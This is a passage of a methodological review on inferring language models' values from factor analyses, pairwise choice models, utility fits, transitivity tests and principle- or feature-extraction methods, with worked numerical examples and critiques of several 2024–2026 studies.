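| Social responsibility | Equity 0.890, empathy 0.885, teamwork 0.872 | 43 | 0.957 |
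| Risk-taking | Challenge 0.812, boldness 0.804, stability −0.701 | 24 | 0.919 |
| Rule-following | Realism 0.708, order 0.694, responsibility 0.682 | 15 | 0.842 |
| Self-competence | Confidence 0.601, impact 0.527, proactivity 0.460 | 6 | 0.761 |
| Rationality | Objectivity 0.705, evidence-based 0.649, logic 0.618 | 4 | 0.722 |

All five alphas exceed the usual threshold of 0.7, but this was partly what the removals were for. The differences between them mostly reflect the number of values in each factor. If k values have an average correlation of r with each other, then

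α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The factor with the highest alpha, 0.957, has 43 values, so its alpha requires an average correlation between values of only 0.34. Rationality has the lowest alpha, 0.722, but because it has four values, that alpha requires an average correlation of 0.39. Rationality is therefore, if anything, slightly more coherent than the factor with the highest alpha.

The factors also group some values that Anthropic's axes separate. Honesty loads at 0.503 on the social responsibility factor, alongside empathy, whereas Anthropic found honesty on one axis and warmth on another. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's axes describe differences between conversations and these factors describe differences between subjects.

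To check that their vocabulary was broad enough, Ye and colleagues looked for the 123 values in 512 real chatbot conversations. They found an average of 47.6 per conversation, compared with the 4.0 that Huang and colleagues' labeller found for Claude. Using a fixed list must explain some of the gap, but such a high average suggests a generous labeller as well as a broad vocabulary.

### Three tests against Schwartz's values

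This study is useful mainly because it compares its factors with Schwartz's values on the same tasks. The last column gives the standards analysts usually apply.

| | Five factors | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 | At least 0.90, preferably 0.95 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | At most 0.08, preferably 0.06 |
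| Accuracy in picking the safer model | 87% | 81% | 74% | 50% is chance |
| Harmlessness after training (higher is better) | −1.26 | Not tested | −1.40 | None |
| Helpfulness after training (higher is better) | 2.16 | Not tested | 2.13 | None |

The first two rows come from *confirmatory factor analysis*, which assigns each value to a factor in advance and checks how well that assignment reproduces the data. The model is

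X = FΛᵀ + ε

where X holds the subjects' scores on the values, F their scores on the factors, Λ the loadings and ε whatever is left over. Each value has a loading on its own factor and zero on the others. The comparative fit index (CFI) takes a baseline in which no two values correlate and measures how much of its misfit the factors remove. RMSEA measures the misfit that remains, adjusted for the model's complexity.

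The five factors have the best CFI and the worst RMSEA of the systems compared, and no system comes near the conventional standard on either measure. Analyses with this many variables often miss the CFI standard even when the structure is roughly right, so I would not treat a CFI of 0.68 as a refutation, though it does not establish the structure either.

The comparison also seems to have favored the five factors, which had fewer values to account for. Ye and colleagues report two further statistics, AIC and BIC, which differ by k(ln n − 2), where k is the number of quantities a model estimates and n is the number of subjects. With 693 subjects, the reported figures imply that the model with Schwartz's four groups estimated 252 quantities and the five-factor model estimated 194. Standard models would estimate exactly that many for 123 and 92 values, respectively. So the Schwartz model apparently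 had to account for the 31 values that the researchers had dropped from their own system.

Two other choices favoured the five factors. An embedding model assigned each value to whichever of Schwartz's categories was closest in meaning, so even words like "punctuality" had to be put in one. The researchers also derived their factors from half of the data and tested them on the other half, but both halves came from the same 33 models and 21 prompts. The test can show that the factors are stable within this set of models and prompts, but not that they would reappear with new ones.

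For the safety test, the researchers gave models prompts from the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench and scored the values in their replies. A linear classifier used those scores to predict which of two models had the higher safety rating on the benchmark. The five factors predicted this best, with 87 ± 9% accuracy, compared with 81 ± 15% for Schwartz's four groups and 74 ± 16% for his ten values, although accuracy varied a lot. The ten values contain more detail than the four groups, so with enough data they should predict at least about as well. Their lower accuracy suggests there were too few models to estimate ten weights reliably.

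This test shows that the factors carry information about safety, but not that they cause safe behaviour. The prediction is also partly circular, because the value scores came from replies to the benchmark's own prompts. For example, if a model explains how to pick a lock when it should refuse, that reply lowers both its safety score and its rule-following score.

The third test used the factors to train a model. The researchers worked out a target level for each value from data on which replies people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to move a model's replies towards the target. Training with the five factors gave slightly better results than training with Schwartz's ten values, but they report no margins of error. Even a large improvement would show only that the factors are useful for setting a training target, not that the model used them before training.

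The targets also conflict with the safety test on self-competence. Safer models scored lower on it, and it had the most negative weight in the safety classifier (−0.89). But its target, which came from the preference data, was the maximum because people preferred replies that scored higher.

### Prompts written from Schwartz's values

Only one of the 21 prompts, "You are a helpful assistant," was neutral. The other 20 told the model to answer as an assistant with a particular desire, such as "having an exciting life". The appendix shows that 19 of these match the 19 values in the later version of Schwartz's theory one to one. The last, about animal welfare, comes from the same list of value descriptions. So 660 of the 693 subjects were models playing a character, and nearly all of those characters came from the theory that the new factors were supposed to replace.

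The prompts came from *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, which measured how far the map of a model's questionnaire answers was from the human map, with 0 as a perfect match. At temperature 0, replacing a plain prompt with these prompts reduced the distance from 0.92 to 0.23 for GPT-4 and from 0.87 to 0.11 for Gemini Pro. Telling a model to care about one value raised its scores on neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle and lowered them on opposite ones. The prompts therefore create correlations between values regardless of any differences between the models.

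A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that models which favour adventure tend to favour autonomy less, with a correlation of −0.5, and that each value has a variance of 1 across models. Prompts move the two values together, with a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 4. If the effects of models and prompts are independent, the correlation across all subjects is

(−0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.54

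A factor analysis would probably put adventure and autonomy in the same factor, although they pull in opposite directions when we compare models.

Ye and colleagues do not report how much of the variation came from prompts. They defend the prompts by saying that these cover a wide range of values and that real applications often give models a role. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe everything models can express. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review from the same group, notes that models display different values under different profiling prompts.

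The factors are largely what we would expect if the prompts had a large influence. Risk-taking has a correlation of −0.69 with Schwartz's conservation group and 0.59 with openness to change, so it is close to one of his two main axes. Rationality is the most interesting exception. Its strongest correlation with any of the ten values is 0.47, with universalism, and none of the prompts asks for logic or evidence. It is the best candidate for a dimension that came from the models rather than the prompts, but it is also the smallest factor.

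Ye and colleagues did run one check with the neutral prompt alone. They scored 17 models on the five factors using two different sets of questions, and the correlation between a model's two profiles averaged 0.87. But each correlation is based on only five pairs of scores. If nearly every model scores high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking, the profiles will match even if the five factors poorly describe how models differ.

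A better check would subtract each prompt's average across the 33 models before running the analysis, which the existing data would allow. Using only the neutral prompt would be cleaner still, but it would leave 33 subjects for 123 values. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats more than 100 subjects as the minimum for a valid factor analysis. It used 156 distinct models and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in their scores on ten benchmarks. An analysis of values would need to control for this general ability, since more capable models may write fuller answers that express more values.

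Plisiecki and colleagues found a dominant component with a neutral prompt, but they used questionnaires, so their result doesn't show how many factors a neutral prompt would produce in free text.

### Many sets of axes for the same data

A second problem, which even perfect data would not solve, is that the space factor analysis finds can be rotated, like a similarity map, without changing how well it fits the data. The table gives invented loadings for four values on factors A and B, and on factors C and D, which are A and B rotated by 45 degrees.

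| Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Logic | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reassurance | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Constructive criticism | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

C is (A − B)/√2 and D is (A + B)/√2. A researcher looking at A and B would probably call them "care" and "reasoning" and conclude that they are independent. Another researcher, looking at C and D, might report a trade-off between comforting and analytical answers, plus a separate dimension of engaging with the problem.

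Both descriptions predict the same correlations. With uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two values is the sum of the products of their loadings. For empathy and reassurance, A and B give 0.80 × 0.57 + 0.00 × (−0.57), or about 0.46, and C and D give 0.57 × 0.80 + 0.57 × 0.00, which is the same. In general, for any rotation matrix Q,

FΛᵀ = (FQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ

so turning the factor scores and the loadings together leaves the predicted data unchanged. If the factors may also correlate, even more sets of axes fit equally well.

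Analysts usually choose between rotations with a rule, most commonly *varimax*, which favors axes on which each value has either a large loading or almost none. In this example it rates the pairs of axes equally, because each pair has two values that each load on only one axis and two that load on both. Choosing the axis that explains the most variance doesn't help either, since all four explain the same amount.

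Adding words to the list would break the tie. Varimax would give A and B if the added words were several near-synonyms for empathy and logic, and C and D if they were near-synonyms for reassurance and constructive criticism. The models could behave identically in both cases, so the word list would determine the axes.

Ye and colleagues do not name a rotation, but they report a correlation of −0.55 between risk-taking and rule-following. Scores on unrotated principal components are uncorrelated, so the analysis must have included a further step, such as a rotation or averaging the values in each factor.

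A linear classifier can reach the same accuracy from any rotation of the five scores, because it can adjust its weights to compensate. The 87% safety result is therefore evidence that the five-dimensional space contains useful information, but not that these five axes, or their names, are the right ones.

Confirmatory factor analysis is more informative here because it requires each value to load only on its own factor, and whether the values meet that requirement depends on the choice of axes. A CFI of 0.68 gives little support to the idea that the values divide cleanly among these five factors.

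A model that weighs empathy and logic separately could therefore produce the same correlations as one that weighs reassurance and constructive criticism. Telling the two apart would require data on the models' choices.

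## Attribute weights and utilities estimated from choices

When a researcher controls how two options differ, a model's choices show how much each difference matters. Researchers analyse these choices in two main ways. Some describe the options by their attributes and estimate an *attribute weight* for each attribute, which is how strongly a difference in that attribute affects the choice. Others give each option a single score, its *utility*, without describing its attributes.

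### The logistic choice model

The standard tool for estimating attribute weights is the logistic choice model. If p is the probability that a model picks option A over option B, then

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β_f (a_f − b_f)

a_f and b_f are the levels of options A and B on attribute f, and β_f is that attribute's weight. β₀ accounts for a tendency to pick an option because it is labeled A. A right-hand side of 0 means a 50% chance of picking A, 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%.

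Suppose researchers have rated draft replies to the café owner low, medium or high for candour and for warmth, and a model compares each pair 20 times. Reply P comes first in half of the comparisons, so we can leave out β₀. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | P's lead in candour | P's lead in warmth | Times the model chose P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 step | 0 | 15 of 20 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 step | 12 of 20 |
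| 3 | +1 step | −2 steps | 11 of 20 |

Pair 1 gives odds of 15 to 5, so one step of candour has a weight of ln 3 = 1.10. Pair 2 gives odds of 12 to 8, so one step of warmth has a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41. One step of candour is therefore worth about 2.7 steps of warmth. In pair 3, these weights give P an advantage of 1.10 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.28, which predicts that the model will choose P 57% of the time. It chose P 55% of the time.

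A rule in which warmth only breaks ties between equally candid replies could also explain these choices. Under that rule, we would expect about 15 choices of P in pair 3, and 20 choices per pair are too few to reliably distinguish 15 from 11. Real studies use many more pairs, most of which differ in several attributes, and a computer finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

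Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted this model to the choices of four fairly small language models, each tested with and without reasoning. The language models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes such as safety and effectiveness. Neither option was better on all four. Freedman and Toni estimated the weights from 400 problems and used them to predict choices on 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, ranging from 65% to 89% depending on the model and subject. When they replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, this irrelevant attribute was the strongest influence on fewer than 2% of choices.

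This is good evidence that the models used the listed attributes, although the attribute a model named as most important was often not the one that most influenced its choices. The descriptions contained almost nothing besides these attributes, so the models had little chance to use one the researchers had not thought of.

When the options are described in realistic text, someone also has to decide which attributes each one has. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) scores the two possible decisions in each clinical case on four values, then estimates one set of weights for each model and one for a pool of 25 physicians. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, an unscored feature could account for part of the result.

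### Kidney allocation and dominant attributes

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one attribute can make up for a shortage of another. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that some models from 2024 and early 2025 hardly made such trade-offs when asked which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

The first experiment used 14 scenarios from an earlier study of people. The patients differed in only one attribute (age, drinking or number of dependants) in nine scenarios, and in more than one in the other five. The models mostly agreed with the human majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients who had fewer.

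The second experiment combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission) to make eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. The researchers compared 30 runs of each model with the answers of 289 people. People generally put age first, but might still favour an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age and health.

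The contrast with people may be smaller than it looks, because the human results pool 289 respondents. If some people always put age first and others always put drinking first, each would be as rigid as DeepSeek, but their average would look like flexible weighing. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a deployed model answers many people's questions, so its range of answers should match the public's. That is a reasonable standard for deployment, but it doesn't show how any one person decides.

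Dominance makes the weights almost meaningless as numbers. The two patients' ages differ in 16 of the 28 pairs, and a model that follows a weighted sum will choose the younger patient in all 16 whenever

w_age > w_drinking + w_health

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, and so do weights of 400, 2 and 1. The logistic model can't distinguish between them. If the language model picks the younger patient every time, p is 1 and ln[p / (1 − p)] is infinite, so a larger weight for age always fits slightly better. Any finite weight that the software reports depends on its settings.

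A *lexicographic* rule, which compares options on the most important attribute and uses the next one only if there is a tie, would also produce the same choices. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls such rules and vetoes "non-compensatory". A third possibility is a *lexicographic semiorder*, which *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) defines as a rule that ignores differences too small to notice.

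Narrower age gaps could separate these explanations. Suppose a heavy drinker of 30 competes with a light drinker of 32. A strict lexicographic rule still favours the younger patient, while a weighted sum or a semiorder could favour the older one. The only age gap in the 28 pairs is 40 years, so they can't show which rule DeepSeek follows.

Finding a veto or threshold would also help with the problem of rotated axes, which a weighted sum does not solve. If a model rejects every reply below a certain level of empathy, however logical it is, that cut-off is a point on the empathy axis and is awkward to describe using other axes.

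### One utility for each outcome

Other researchers don't break the options into attributes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the outcomes.

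There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers tested only some of them, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities or few comparisons so far. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats each outcome's utility as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

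where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer *cycles*, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triads were cycles, compared with the 25% that random choices would give. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

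A utility scale can also give exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives saved in different countries, fitted a curve of the form U = a ln N + b for each country, where U is utility and N is the number of lives, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. The calculation does not show whether GPT-4o was responding to nationality itself, to something it associates with each country, or to the way people usually write about deaths there.

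More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose, for example, that a model's choices between four replies to the café owner give these utilities.

| Draft reply | Utility | Questions the forecast | Suggests a next step | Sentences about money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the forecast and suggests a market stall | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Questions the forecast | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests a market stall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
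| Praises the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model might give questioning the forecast a weight of 2 and suggesting a next step a weight of 1, or it might just prefer replies that talk more about money. Both explanations reproduce the utilities exactly, so no number of further comparisons of these four replies would distinguish them. A new reply could, such as a draft that questions the forecast in a single sentence. Its utility would be 2 under the first explanation and 1 under the second.

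A utility scale may also apply only to the kind of question that produced it. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the work 76.8% of the time when the model was just urged to do well, so they could detect extra effort. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether each of six models' numerical answers to different types of question could come from a single utility measured in dollars, and rejects this for every model.

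### A transitivity test on seven moral principles

Preferences are *transitive* if they contain no cycles. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less order in moral choices than the utility results would suggest. They based seven principles on Moral Foundations Theory, splitting care into physical and emotional care and adding liberty. Each one-sentence vignette described a violation of one principle, and the models had to say which of two violations was worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs. They used six sets of vignettes, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

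Instead of sampling answers, they read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word. They then ran three tests on each set:

- whether a single ranking of the principles agrees with the more probable answer to every pair, which 36 of the 60 sets passed;
- whether the model also gives every one of those answers a probability of at least 90%, which eight passed;
- whether the probabilities could come from a mixture of several rankings, which 13 passed.

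Only GPT-5.2 came close to a consistent ordering. It passed the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second test in 6. No other model passed the second test more than once.

Reversing the order of the two vignettes changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed at all, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the first and third tests, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the model's average ranking matched none of its separate rankings.

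Part of the gap between this study and *Utility Engineering* comes from how they count cycles. *Utility Engineering* reports the share of triads that form cycles, whereas Wasson and colleagues fail a whole set if any of its 35 triads forms one. If 1% of triads formed cycles, independently of each other, only about 70% of sets would pass (0.99³⁵ = 0.70). A pass rate of 60% is therefore compatible with a low rate of cycles, and it is far above the 0.24% expected from random choices. However, triads share pairs, so cycles tend to cluster, and the failed sets may contain many. Even after averaging, 11 of Llama 4's 35 triads were cycles, slightly more than we would expect from random choices.

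The mixture test requires that P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) be no more than 1 for any three principles x, y and z. This is strict enough to fail a model whose probabilities are 99%, 99% and 97%, because the expression equals 1.01, even though few people would call that model's preferences disordered.

The two teams also treat the order of the options differently. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the model always picks "A" when it is indifferent, so they averaged over both orders and counted such pairs as 50–50. This also made the utilities fit better. Wasson and colleagues analysed each order separately, so the same habit would count as two opposite preferences. If they always listed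 the principles in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first vignette would produce a perfectly consistent ranking in that sequence, and the reverse ranking when the order was swapped.

The stimuli probably matter as well. Many of the 500 outcomes differ greatly in value, so a model is unlikely to choose inconsistently between, for example, an asteroid impact and a kayak. The moral vignettes in each set have similar severity, so small effects of wording can reverse a choice. The vignettes also differ in more than the principle violated. In the most severe set, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), while an ambassador jokes about Americans' stupidity (loyalty). People rated the physical care violation as worse than the loyalty violation in this set and every other. The models' average ranking may therefore partly reflect severity, and a preference for one vignette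 over another is weak evidence about the principles behind them.

The models' age can't explain the difference, since the transitivity test used newer models. But Wasson and colleagues had to turn reasoning off to read the probabilities, and models that reason before answering might be more consistent. They also excluded Claude, whose probabilities are not available. GPT-5.2's lead would fit the finding that coherence rises with capability, but five models are too few to show a trend.

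A model whose choices form cycles may also still have evaluative dimensions. Suppose it follows a semiorder that picks the younger patient if the age gap is at least 15 years, and otherwise picks the lighter drinker. The patients are a heavy drinker of 30, a moderate drinker of 40 and a light drinker of 50. The rule picks the 40-year-old over the 30-year-old and the 50-year-old over the 40-year-old, because those age gaps are only 10 years. It then picks the 30-year-old over the 50-year-old, because that gap is 20 years. These choices form a cycle, even though the model applies the same two dimensions in the same way every time.

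Mixing several rankings can also produce cyclic preferences. If a model follows the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents a statistical method for recovering the separate orders from such choices. Fitting a single utility scale would treat the disagreement between them as noise.

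### Letting models decline to choose

All of these estimates depend on the answers that researchers allow. Mahajan and colleagues found that the match between models' stated and revealed preferences rose or fell sharply with the response format. They tested 16 values drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. They ranked each model's stated values by how often each value won abstract comparisons, and its revealed values by the choices the model made in 3,000 dilemmas.

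When models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice turns all of these answers into apparent preferences. The format also affects whether stated and revealed values appear to match more closely in more capable models. The rank correlation between capability and this match was 0.58 across 16 models when the researchers allowed neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons. When they forced a choice in both settings, the correlation was −0.2, which is not statistically different from zero.

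Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions for the dilemmas. This rarely brought its choices closer to the ranking, and for Claude models the match got worse. A model may be unable to apply a list of 16 priorities to a complicated case, or the ranking may leave out what determines its choice.

Models do not always choose a neutral option when they have one. Dickerson and colleagues let them flip a coin to decide who got the kidney and tried other wordings, including "I need more information", but the models rarely used these options. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

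Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers from their rankings, but these answers can help estimate attribute weights. If two replies differ only in warmth and the model rates them equal, warmth probably has little weight in that case. If the replies differ in both warmth and candour and the model still rates them equal, both attributes may have little weight, or the two differences may cancel out. Testing each difference separately would show which.

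### Over 300,000 value conflicts

The studies above began with short lists of attributes, outcomes or principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) started from a much longer list, the 3,307 values from Claude's conversations. Its main aim was to find gaps in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, but its data can also show where models make different value judgments.

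They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write a request for each pair that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. These models also wrote versions in which the user favoured one of the two values. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the resulting set of more than 300,000 varied scenarios.

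For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favours it. The researchers used a language model to place each answer on the scales. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure:

D = max[SD(scores on value 1), SD(scores on value 2)]

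They counted a D of 1.5 or more as high. D is 1.5 if six models score 5 and six score 2, but only about 1.4 if eleven score 5 and one scores 0. A case where a single model disagrees sharply with all the others can therefore fall below the cutoff.

At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Some of this disagreement seems to come from unclear guidance. All five OpenAI models broke OpenAI's specification in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. The three language models that judged compliance agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, which also suggests that the specification is open to interpretation.

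The values that models expressed more often also differed by company: ethical responsibility for Claude models, efficiency for OpenAI's models, and emotional depth for Gemini and Grok. These patterns probably exaggerate how much the models differ in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues looked for them only in high-disagreement scenarios and asked Claude 4 Opus to name the values that set each model's answer apart from the rest. They also acknowledge that the list of values favours those that Claude expresses most, and that using Claude models as judges could add further bias.

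Disagreement between models is a good way to find scenarios worth studying, but it doesn't show why the models disagree. In one scenario, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for doing so, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. The two models may weigh fairness and profit differently, or one may be more likely to follow the company's apparent preference. The versions of the scenario in which the user takes a side could help separate these explanations. If GPT-4.1 favoured profit only when the user did, deference to the user would explain its answer better than a low weight on fairness.

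## Principles and internal features that explain choices

A choice model can estimate how much candour matters only if someone has listed candour as an attribute. Several methods now derive the list of attributes from data. Some compare chosen options with rejected ones and look for differences that tend to go with being chosen. Others search a network's activations for directions that correspond to values. Researchers built the first kind to explain people's choices, mostly the ratings that companies use to train chatbots, so applying it to a model's own choices takes some adjustment.

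### Inverse Constitutional AI

In *constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles, and a language model follows it to judge which of two responses is better. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start with the judgments and look for the short list of principles, or constitution, that best lets a language model reproduce them:

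maximise agreement(p₀, p_M(c)) subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p₀ stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices that model M makes when it follows constitution c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The search has five steps:

1. Propose. A language model sees two responses and the one that won, and suggests principles that would explain the result, such as "select the more polite output".
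2. Cluster. An algorithm groups principles whose embeddings are similar.
3. Keep one. The researchers pick one principle at random from each group.
4. Test. A language model applies each principle to each pair and reports whether it favours the first response, favours the second or is not relevant.
5. Filter. The researchers drop principles that don't help to reproduce the choices and principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keep the top n.

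The last two steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, agreement fell on every dataset they tried. A language model can easily propose a plausible reason for a choice, so most of the evidence comes from checking that reason against other choices.

The researchers first tested the method on choices whose rules they knew. They made 30 pairs using three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs or lemon ice cream to raspberry, and the constitutions often came close to those rules. This is good evidence that the method can recover a rule that produced the choices, at least when the rules are simple and each applies to its own ten pairs.

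A constitution did not help at first with real choices, which came from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs each rated by four people. GPT-4o already mostly agreed with these people, so the researchers reversed the labels to make the less popular response always win. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 new reversed pairs, compared with 27% without a constitution. When 324 pairs were used to derive the constitution and another 324 to test it, the figures were 61% and 34%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing, even with the same constitutions.

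Despite these gains, the constitutions reproduced the choices less well than the single rule "pick the response GPT-4o likes less". GPT-4o agrees with 27% of the reversed labels, so that rule would agree with about 73%.

### The five steps on a model's own choices

Suppose a model has chosen between two draft replies to each of 200 requests for feedback, including the café owner's. A second model proposes reasons for the choices, and clustering reduces these to four principles. The numbers are invented.

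| Principle | Pairs it applies to | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the reply that names the most serious flaw | 120 | 90 | 30 | +60 |
| Pick the longer reply | 190 | 120 | 70 | +50 |
| Pick the reply that suggests a small trial first | 14 | 13 | 1 | +12 |
| Pick the more encouraging reply | 150 | 70 | 80 | −10 |

The filter removes encouragement, which is wrong more often than right. It also removes the small trial, which is right 13 times out of 14 but applies to only 7% of the pairs. The filter can therefore remove a principle that rarely applies but is almost always right when it does. A researcher interested in such cases can collect more of them or lower the threshold.

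Findeis and colleagues' results show that a principle's coverage and accuracy can differ widely. In AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 12% of pairs but matched 73% of people's choices where it applied. In PRISM, a collection of conversations on values and controversial topics, a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 97% of pairs and matched 58% of choices.

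The two surviving principles in the invented example often favour the same reply, because a reply that names a serious flaw is usually longer. Suppose they favour different replies in 40 pairs, and the model follows the flaw principle in 30 of these, which is evidence for that principle. But in the 70 pairs to which only the length principle applies, the model chooses the longer reply 50 times, so length seems to count too. If the two principles had disagreed in only three pairs, they would have explained the choices about equally well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and warn that their method cannot show which principles the original raters used.

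Ranking principles one at a time handles such overlap crudely. A researcher could instead code each principle as +1, −1 or 0 for each pair and estimate all the weights together with a logistic choice model.

Choosing a judge model to reproduce the choices is harder here than with human data. If the judge is the model under study, it can probably reproduce its own choices without a constitution, so any sensible-looking list of principles would seem to work. The same problem arises with a different model that has similar preferences, as it did with GPT-4o on the original AlpacaEval labels. The figure to report is how much the constitution increases the judge's agreement with the choices, preferably for a judge that often disagrees with the model under study when it has no constitution.

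### Sparse autoencoders

Inverse Constitutional AI begins with reasons in words. Another family of methods finds the differences first and names them afterwards, using a *sparse autoencoder*.

At each layer, a language model represents text as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each list from a few directions, which it takes from a large set called a *dictionary*. One common version works like this:

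z = TopK[W_enc(x − b)]

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant offset. W_enc gives every direction in the dictionary a score, and TopK sets all but the K highest scores to zero. W_dec then adds up the remaining directions, weighted by their scores, to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂. A direction together with its score is called a *feature*, and nobody specifies the features in advance.

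Suppose the activations are two numbers, 1.2 and 1.6, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network could use 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, or 2 of the third alone. If K is 1, only the third gives an exact reconstruction. Ordinary factor analysis gives no reason to choose one set of axes over a rotated set that fits equally well, but this preference for short descriptions does. The reason is good only if the model builds its activations from a few parts at a time.

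### Features of human preference data

The method can also use numbers from outside the model making the choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used it to study what people like in chatbot responses. They turned both responses in a pair into embeddings, subtracted one from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. GPT-5 read five pairs that scored high on a feature and described how the responses differed. A logistic model then estimated how each feature affected the choice, holding the difference in length constant.

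The first two steps don't use data on choices. They find what the researchers call *measurable preferences*, the differences between the responses, which a choice could therefore reveal. The last step finds the *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict which response was chosen.

Participants in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets got the same instruction to start conversations about values, but they chose between different kinds of responses. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differed more in content. If a model's choices show no sign of a dimension, a researcher should first check whether the options differed on it.

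Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some results for five of them, as changes in the predicted chance that a response wins. The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
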